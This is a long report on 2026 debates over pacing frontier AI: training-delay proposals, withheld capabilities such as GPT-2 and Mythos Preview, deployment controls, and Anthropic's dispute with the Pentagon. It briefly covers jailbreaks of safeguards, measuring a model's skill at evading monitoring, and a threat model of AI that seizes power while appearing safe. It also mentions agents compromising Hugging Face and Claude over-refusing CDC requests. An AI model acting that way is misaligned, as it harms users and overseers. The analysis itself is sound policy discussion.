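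By September 2026, some leaders of frontier AI development were saying it was moving too fast. According to Axios, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. It would also let the government block risky training. To limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

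Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". Most of his proposals concern how to build it, so they assume that building will continue. The exception is the power to block training, which would let someone other than the developer decide against a model before it exists.

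Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. No security incident had forced the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. This is a clear example of a developer deliberating before it builds, and it fits Gan's argument for pausing early. But Anthropic decided on the delay alone and could have decided otherwise, since nine months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause.

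Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on stronger ones. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. The wait begins only after training, when the weights already exist, and staff may use the model for other work during it. It therefore addresses recursive self-improvement but not theft or most other misuse.

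OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* came out on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first threshold lies, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The argument for shared limits is that a company that holds back alone falls behind, and Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's own pause in September had a "real competitive cost".

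OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also suggests a check within the training stage, which would require companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those made in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

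Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure of capability, which Pachocki had proposed earlier in November. Its main advantage is that a company can predict perplexity before a training run begins and measure it throughout, so it could decline to start a run that would cross the limit.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks. Perplexity doesn't measure the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Developers could also make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that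 flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore track three other things alongside loss: how capable the fully trained model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure a model's final capability or its skill at evasion until it has been trained. Loss is available early enough to prevent a training run, but it is a poor measure of the danger. Any limit on development therefore has to trade accuracy against early warning. Kaplan's suggestion to combine the measures is sensible because a limit based on loss could at least restrict the largest jumps beforehand.

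Critics outside the companies mostly want something stronger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which companies stop lowering perplexity for at least a few months. They think this would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down. They agree that developers could cheat, since someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly.

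One alternative is to limit the resources instead of the result. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting how much computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. This limit would apply at the very first stage, and a company could comply without forecasting anything. But it is hard to decide what counts as capability research, and companies would be tempted to relabel it as safety work. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that covers some harmless activities to one that misses important ones.

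Outsiders would also need enough access to check. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if the aim is to slow the field down, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's word, which would be a poor basis for a government order to stop a training run.

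In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the reception of Amodei's plan outside Anthropic as chilly. One reason for suspicion is that the rules might benefit the company proposing them, because an established developer can bear the cost of audits and waiting periods more easily than a new one. That objection is weaker against the power to block training, which would most restrict the companies building the strongest models.

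Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. Amodei calls his an early outline, and Altman and Brockman addressed theirs to other developers. Lehane wrote in September that several serious proposals for frontier safety were taking shape in Congress and urged it to act before it adjourned. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

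## AI capabilities that were built and then withheld or restricted

No rule makes a company ask permission to train a frontier model, so people usually start arguing about a dangerous capability after a company has it. Some developers have then withheld the model or given it only to people they trust. Somebody else has usually had something comparable within weeks or months.

### GPT-2 and Voice Engine

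OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights, few by current standards, and could extend a sentence or two into a page of passable prose. OpenAI published a paper about the model but held back the full version because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

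Many researchers objected. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others complained that they could not check the results or study defenses without the model. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already predicted that safety concerns would make it publish less, but the public debate about this model began only when it was finished.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and let a few research groups study the full model. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced a copy in June and planned to publish it, but decided against it after discussing the precedent with OpenAI and others. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size, built largely from OpenAI's paper. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, nearly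 eleven weeks after Gokaslan and Cohen published their model and just under nine months after OpenAI first announced GPT-2. It reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Leahy's restraint had no lasting effect, because one other team was willing to publish. It is also hard to show that OpenAI's delay prevented any harm, since the feared flood of fake news did not follow the release. OpenAI could not have known that in February. It used the delay to study how credible people found the text and how well software could detect it.

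OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, in late 2022. It announced the model in March 2024, saying that it hoped to start a discussion before deciding whether to offer it widely. A year later it still had not released it widely. The public could already buy voice cloning from the start-up ElevenLabs, which had opened its service in January 2023. Within days of that opening, people were using the service to fake celebrities' voices. OpenAI had also used Voice Engine to read text aloud in ChatGPT in a few preset voices, so it was withholding only the ability to copy any voice.

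### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organizations, evaluate the model, but made the decision itself. Anthropic says the restriction was not required by its safety framework, the company's written procedure for dangerous models.

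Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organizations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

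On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched a successor for the public, selling one underlying model under two names. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Existing Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

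The new model was at least roughly as capable as the old one, so the danger had not shrunk, and Anthropic's case rested on the safeguards. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had made progress toward one in a brief trial. Anthropic admitted that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. It said its priority was to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards blocked too much.

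Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recounts that on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic announced that a US government export control directive required it to cut off foreign nationals. The company disabled both models for all customers. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return for a small group of defenders, and Fortune (2026) reported that the government had feared people could get around the guardrails. Officials cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because Anthropic could vet everyone who used it. The government relaxed the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

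Anthropic has since made the two-name arrangement a standing one. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three levels of access for vetted security teams. Under Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, anyone can use Fable, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5. Seven months after keeping this level of capability off the market, Anthropic was selling it at a lower price and requiring an application for the most dangerous uses.

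Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

### How soon others caught up with Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. By 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do it in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

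Ten runs are too few to rank two models that close together. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, while most people still had no access to the first. The newer version completed the same network in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5, and also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

OpenAI can monitor its customers and cut off their access, so its success did not make the capability available to everyone, as publishing the weights would. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

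On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and it gave selected security partners access first. This was the Glasswing plan on a much shorter schedule. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The model was out by late September. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and wrote that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived".

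That would put the delay at about five months, but other measurements suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had separately put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, on an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks. The two findings are consistent if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of a competitor's model.

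Some Chinese developers were further behind than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a July comparison of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The typical gap between open and closed models is therefore a poor guide to when a particular capability will spread, because that depends on the first developer able and willing to publish it.

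### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

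The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The debate over disclosure therefore took place in private, and the public learned of it when it was largely over. Nobody outside can say how long it lasted, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery along with the methods. They say they looked in the first place because they wanted to know what a model can do before releasing it, and to give defenders time to act.

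By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) had described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The company seems to follow a sensible rule of publishing weaknesses in cryptography that nobody depends on yet and withholding those that could expose real data.

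Keeping a mathematical result secret is harder in some ways than keeping a model secret. Stealing a model requires copying an enormous file, but a researcher can simply remember the main idea of a proof. Rivals can also find the result themselves, and they now know it exists. Franck's group wanted to keep America's rivals unsure about the atomic bomb for the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up some of that protection to get people to change their systems. They probably had little choice, since nobody will spend heavily on replacing cryptography without being told why.

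### Whether people use a capability once it exists

In the worked example, r was the chance that somebody uses a capability even though its builders have found it harmful. This can happen in at least three ways: the builders release it, somebody else replicates it, or the builders keep using it internally. The cases differ a good deal in each of these respects.

| Capability | Release by the maker | Replication by others | Use while restricted |
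|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | In full, after almost nine months | After six months | Study by partner groups |
| Voice Engine | Not within a year of its announcement | On public sale 14 months before the announcement | Preset voices in ChatGPT |
| Mythos Preview | Successor with safeguards, after nine weeks | A close rival after three weeks; open weights after about five months by Anthropic's account | Anthropic's staff; Glasswing partners |
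| GLM-5.3 | Weights planned after two weeks; out by late September | Comparable closed models already existed | Selected security partners |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | None so far | Two companies found weaknesses separately | Not public |

Makers released three of the five capabilities, or a successor with equal ability, within nine months. These releases don't count equally toward r, so we can't infer that r is 60%. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview would be harmful without strong safeguards and then released a model that had them, so that release counts toward r only if people defeat the safeguards. Z.ai's release counts for much more, because users can strip the safeguards from published weights. GPT-2 differs from both because OpenAI had largely stopped believing that the model was dangerous by the time it released it.

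Others replicated the capability, or came close, in every case where we can tell. But a developer who builds something first is responsible only for the replication it causes or speeds up. ElevenLabs did not need OpenAI's help, and OpenAI must have been far along with GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Brown graduates, however, worked from OpenAI's paper. Competitors can also *distill* a model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this to Claude, and Fable's classifiers are meant to detect them.

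Internal use is the hardest to see from outside and probably the most common. Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview before anyone else and kept access to it throughout the restriction. A company that withholds a model can still build on what it learned from making it. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, then trained a successor more than a hundred times larger and was selling access to it by summer 2020. After the cryptography findings, both companies said they were adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones, so they evidently regard use by their own staff as a risk.

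Even modest risks add up across the three routes. If each had an independent 20% chance of leading to harmful use, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The 20% figure is only an illustration, since five cases are not enough to estimate a real one. The cases do suggest that a maker's promise of restraint covers only one of the three routes, or at most two.

### Learning from real use

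OpenAI calls its usual approach *iterative deployment*. The company releases increasingly capable systems, watches how people use them and adjusts its safeguards. In a February 2023 essay, Sam Altman argued that gradual releases give the public and governments time to understand and adapt to AI, and that developers learn more this way than by trying to plan everything in advance.

OpenAI had expected people to misuse its language models mainly for political disinformation. In 2022 it reported that misuse of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had been much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products. A committee trying to foresee the problems in 2019 would probably have focused on elections.

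As Gans's model implies, learning through deployment works best when people can reverse their mistakes. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everybody when the government objected, but Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.3. Iterative deployment also assumes that each release is a small step from the one before, and a model seven months ahead of the trend is a larger one.

The approach supports releasing a model more than it supports building the next one, because a company could learn from its existing systems for a year without training anything stronger. In practice, competition and the need for revenue make that unlikely, so the learning period tends to end when the next model is ready, whether or not people have learned enough.

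### Giving defenders the capability first

Cybersecurity offers a more specific reason to build early. Attackers and defenders both want to find flaws in software, and a defender who finds one first can repair it. If attackers will soon have capable models anyway, defenders should have them first. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Glasswing are evidence for this, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it.

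A company that builds first for the sake of defenders also has to decide who counts as a defender. After OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use American frontier models in its investigation, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai similarly argues that publishing weights helps defenders, and describes it as giving the world an "open shield". But attackers get the weights on the same day, and a small hospital with no security staff may never use them.

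Defenders do not always need the capability itself. Having the model helps them find flaws in millions of lines of code, but to protect themselves against the cryptographic weaknesses, most only need a warning to switch to the new standards. That warning gives them nearly all of the benefit, and the methods would mainly help attackers. This is a good reason to look for such weaknesses early, but not to share the results widely.

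### The case against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026 on a blog associated with the AI Futures Project, argues that well-meant delays may do harm. Its author worries most about AI systems that seize power, for their own ends or for a small group of people. A company will probably build such a system by having an earlier model do much of the research. If the earlier model has bad goals, it can pass them on. By the time anyone asks whether the final system is safe to release, it may be so good at appearing safe, or so useful to its owners, that nobody stops it.

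On this view, as on METR's, a check before release can come too late. Delaying release also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has. Outside researchers cannot study the latest model, only a few people can use it, and the public underestimates how far AI has come. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. The author would even prefer companies to publicly release models that can almost automate AI research before using them for that research, and thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

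According to the essay, delaying a model's public release reduces misuse in the short term, has unclear effects over the following few years and is probably harmful in the long run. A public model helps other companies do AI research and so speeds up the whole field, which the essay describes as perhaps the greatest drawback of release. Delaying release might also accustom people to the idea of delaying internal use, which would make it a useful first step.

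A company can close some of the gap in public knowledge without releasing a model, because people can learn from a credible announcement that a capability exists. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a long report on it, and outside bodies tested the model. AISI says that April's advances prompted international warnings about cyber risk. The essay argues that giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefit, because people understand a model's abilities better by using it. That is true of the millions who will never read a technical report, but it seems less true of governments, which can ask for access.

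The argument is strongest against a company that delays release but continues its internal work as before. It does not support building first and deliberating afterwards. If the most important use of a model is to build the next one, people need to deliberate before that use begins, which may be months before the public hears about the model.

### Projects that leave no record

All of these cases are public because somebody chose to announce them. A team that rejects an idea in conversation seldom writes it down, and a company that quietly shelves a finished model has good reasons not to advertise it. Suppose developers build 20 worrying capabilities, silently abandon 15 and announce the other five, four of which they later release. An outsider who counts the announced cases will think developers release 80% of the capabilities they worry about, when they actually release 20%.

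Shelved projects occasionally become public. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that the company had built technology to identify people from photographs of their faces and had withheld it. He thought it was the only technology Google had built and then withheld. Almost nine years later, the *New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI, a small start-up, was selling American police forces a tool that did much the same thing, using billions of pictures taken from the web. Google kept withholding its technology, which may have delayed the capability for years, far longer than in any of the recent cases.

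A withheld capability may also have been used without any public record. Companies rarely publish everything their staff do with unreleased models, and thieves don't disclose what they have taken. An intelligence agency that had already found the cryptographic weaknesses would have had strong reason to exploit them secretly.

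## Who decides how a finished AI model is used

The maker of a finished AI model can set terms for its use through a usage policy, a license or a contract. Whether the maker can stop someone who ignores those terms depends mostly on whose computers run the model. In Thomas Douglas's view, makers may leave decisions about use to others only if those others actually assess the use, and some arrangements come much closer to meeting that condition than others.

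### Models offered as a service

When a company offers a model as a service, it can check requests as they arrive and close the accounts of customers who break its usage policy. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes. The training and safeguards can prevent a use directly, while the agreement mainly gives Anthropic grounds to act after it notices a violation.

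These layers can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, because its safeguards gave too little weight to who was asking. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its work.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, divides decisions about use among users, OpenAI, and the model. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Users make most of the decisions, because the model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of that. OpenAI keeps some decisions for itself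 by setting firm boundaries, which in the 2025 version ruled out helping with weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance. When instructions don't cover a situation, OpenAI relies on the model's judgment.

A company that relies on its model's judgment is still responsible for how the model is used. OpenAI shapes its models' judgment through training, so it still makes decisions about their use, but in general terms and in advance. A model's judgment is also limited by the information available to it. Somebody building a surveillance system could ask for ordinary database code, and nothing in the request would reveal what the code was for.

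People assess how hosted models are used, but with gaps. The maker decides which kinds of use to forbid, software checks individual requests, and the customer, who knows what the model is being used for, is supposed to judge the rest.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see or refuse users' requests. Many developers use standard software licenses, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that don't limit how the model may be used. Others attach conditions, as Meta does for its Llama models. Its license includes a policy that prohibits military use, among other things. Meta can terminate the license of anyone who breaks the policy, and they must then delete the model.

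Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutions, had used a Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorized and against its policy, but it could not switch the model off and had little prospect of making a foreign army delete its copy. Its ban on military use therefore mainly restrained people who cared about complying with it. A few days later, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

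Users can also remove the model's safeguards, so the maker's last effective decision is whether to publish the model. The maker ought to assess the likely uses when making that decision, because nobody else is required to under the license.

### Providers and deployers in European law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties mainly to *providers*, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and *deployers*, who use a system in their professional work. For example, a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model is the tool's provider, and an employer who screens applicants with it is a deployer.

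The provider of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it what the model can and cannot do. If the model poses systemic risks, the provider must also assess and reduce them. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or lending, must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Deployers of such systems must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the systems and watch for problems. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system.

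Anyone who adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This rule addresses the problem that Widder and Nafus found among engineers, each of whom could assume that the next person in the chain would deal with harm. A few uses, such as social scoring, are illegal for both makers and users.

As written, this arrangement best meets Douglas's condition, but the duties for high-risk systems have not started. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed some of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Until then, companies can sell and use such systems without anyone having to make these assessments. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which include some of the most dangerous uses.

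### Google and Project Maven

The best-known early dispute over military AI concerned Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to analyze drone video with machine learning. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

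The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles in February 2025.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had a much closer relationship with the Pentagon when the two fell out in 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention.

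In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

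Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

### The argument over authority

Hegseth made the government's case on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Bronowski had said much the same about the staff of Harwell. Congress decides what the military may lawfully do, courts can enforce those limits, and voters can replace the president, but they can't vote out Amodei. If suppliers could add their own prohibitions, military policy would depend on the moral views of whoever made the best software, and people who support Anthropic's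 two restrictions might object to another company's.

The Pentagon also had a practical concern, because a commander cannot safely plan around a tool if its supplier may object halfway through an operation. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty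 created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

Amodei (2026) conceded in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military, and said that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. Anthropic claimed only that it could choose what to sell Claude for, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

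Anthropic explained both exceptions in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. It objected to mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. During the negotiations, Amodei had also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

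The reliability argument is like a manufacturer's warning that a machine is not fit for a job. Anthropic is well placed to give it, because it trained the models and studied how they fail. The warning would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. According to a copy of Amodei's February statement, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

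Anthropic has no comparable expertise on surveillance. Its judgment there was moral and political, so it had to rely on something like the right of conscientious objection that Bronowski allowed scientists.

The democratic argument is therefore strong against a supplier that tries to direct military operations and weaker against one that declines to supply a tool. If Anthropic declines, the government can still do anything the law allows, and Hegseth himself said that it had many other vendors. The argument would be much stronger if only one company could provide the capability, because its refusal would then determine the policy. The argument also depends on elected representatives having considered the use in question, and a use can be lawful simply because Congress has not yet considered it.

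### What Anthropic could prevent

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, but according to the court's findings, the company had no technical means of exercising one. The limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, and could not change or shut down a model once it was in place. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave requests a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not read the scores, so the company might never have found out if an official had used the model to spy on Americans.

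For Anthropic, this was closer to publishing a model's weights than to running a service, except that the Pentagon would need the company for the next version. That dependence mattered to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

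Every AI developer settles part of how people can use a model while training it, so no contract can leave use entirely to the customer. That is weak evidence that Anthropic in particular was dangerous. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and the Pentagon did not explain in its official record why those tests would miss a hidden limit. At the hearing in May, one judge called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

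### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work; bad motives are not required |
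| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Unlawfully denied beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both courts could be right about what counts as a risk, because the two laws define it differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with the California court on that point. They do disagree about why the government acted. Rita Lin, the California judge, relied on posts in which the president and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and arrogance, and on a memorandum in which the Pentagon complained about the company's statements to the press. She also pointed out that officials kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two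 sides were "very close".

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the refusal itself. It had already declined in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained vital technology during an active conflict, and that they considered the harm to one company relatively limited.

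Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" if the chain of command was the concern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The dispute is about whether the government may also label the company a security threat. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, thought the 2018 law was never meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to either agree or be labelled a security threat.

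A right to refuse is less useful when refusing is very expensive. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. A large company may survive that loss, but a smaller supplier with the same objection would probably sign.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

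### Whether anyone assessed the two uses

Anthropic assessed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance before it refused to support them. It is less clear who in the government assessed them. In October, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They argued that a lawful process would have considered the specific risks of the two uses. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they wrote that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use one lawfully. They also wrote that it had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the country's commitment to follow international law.

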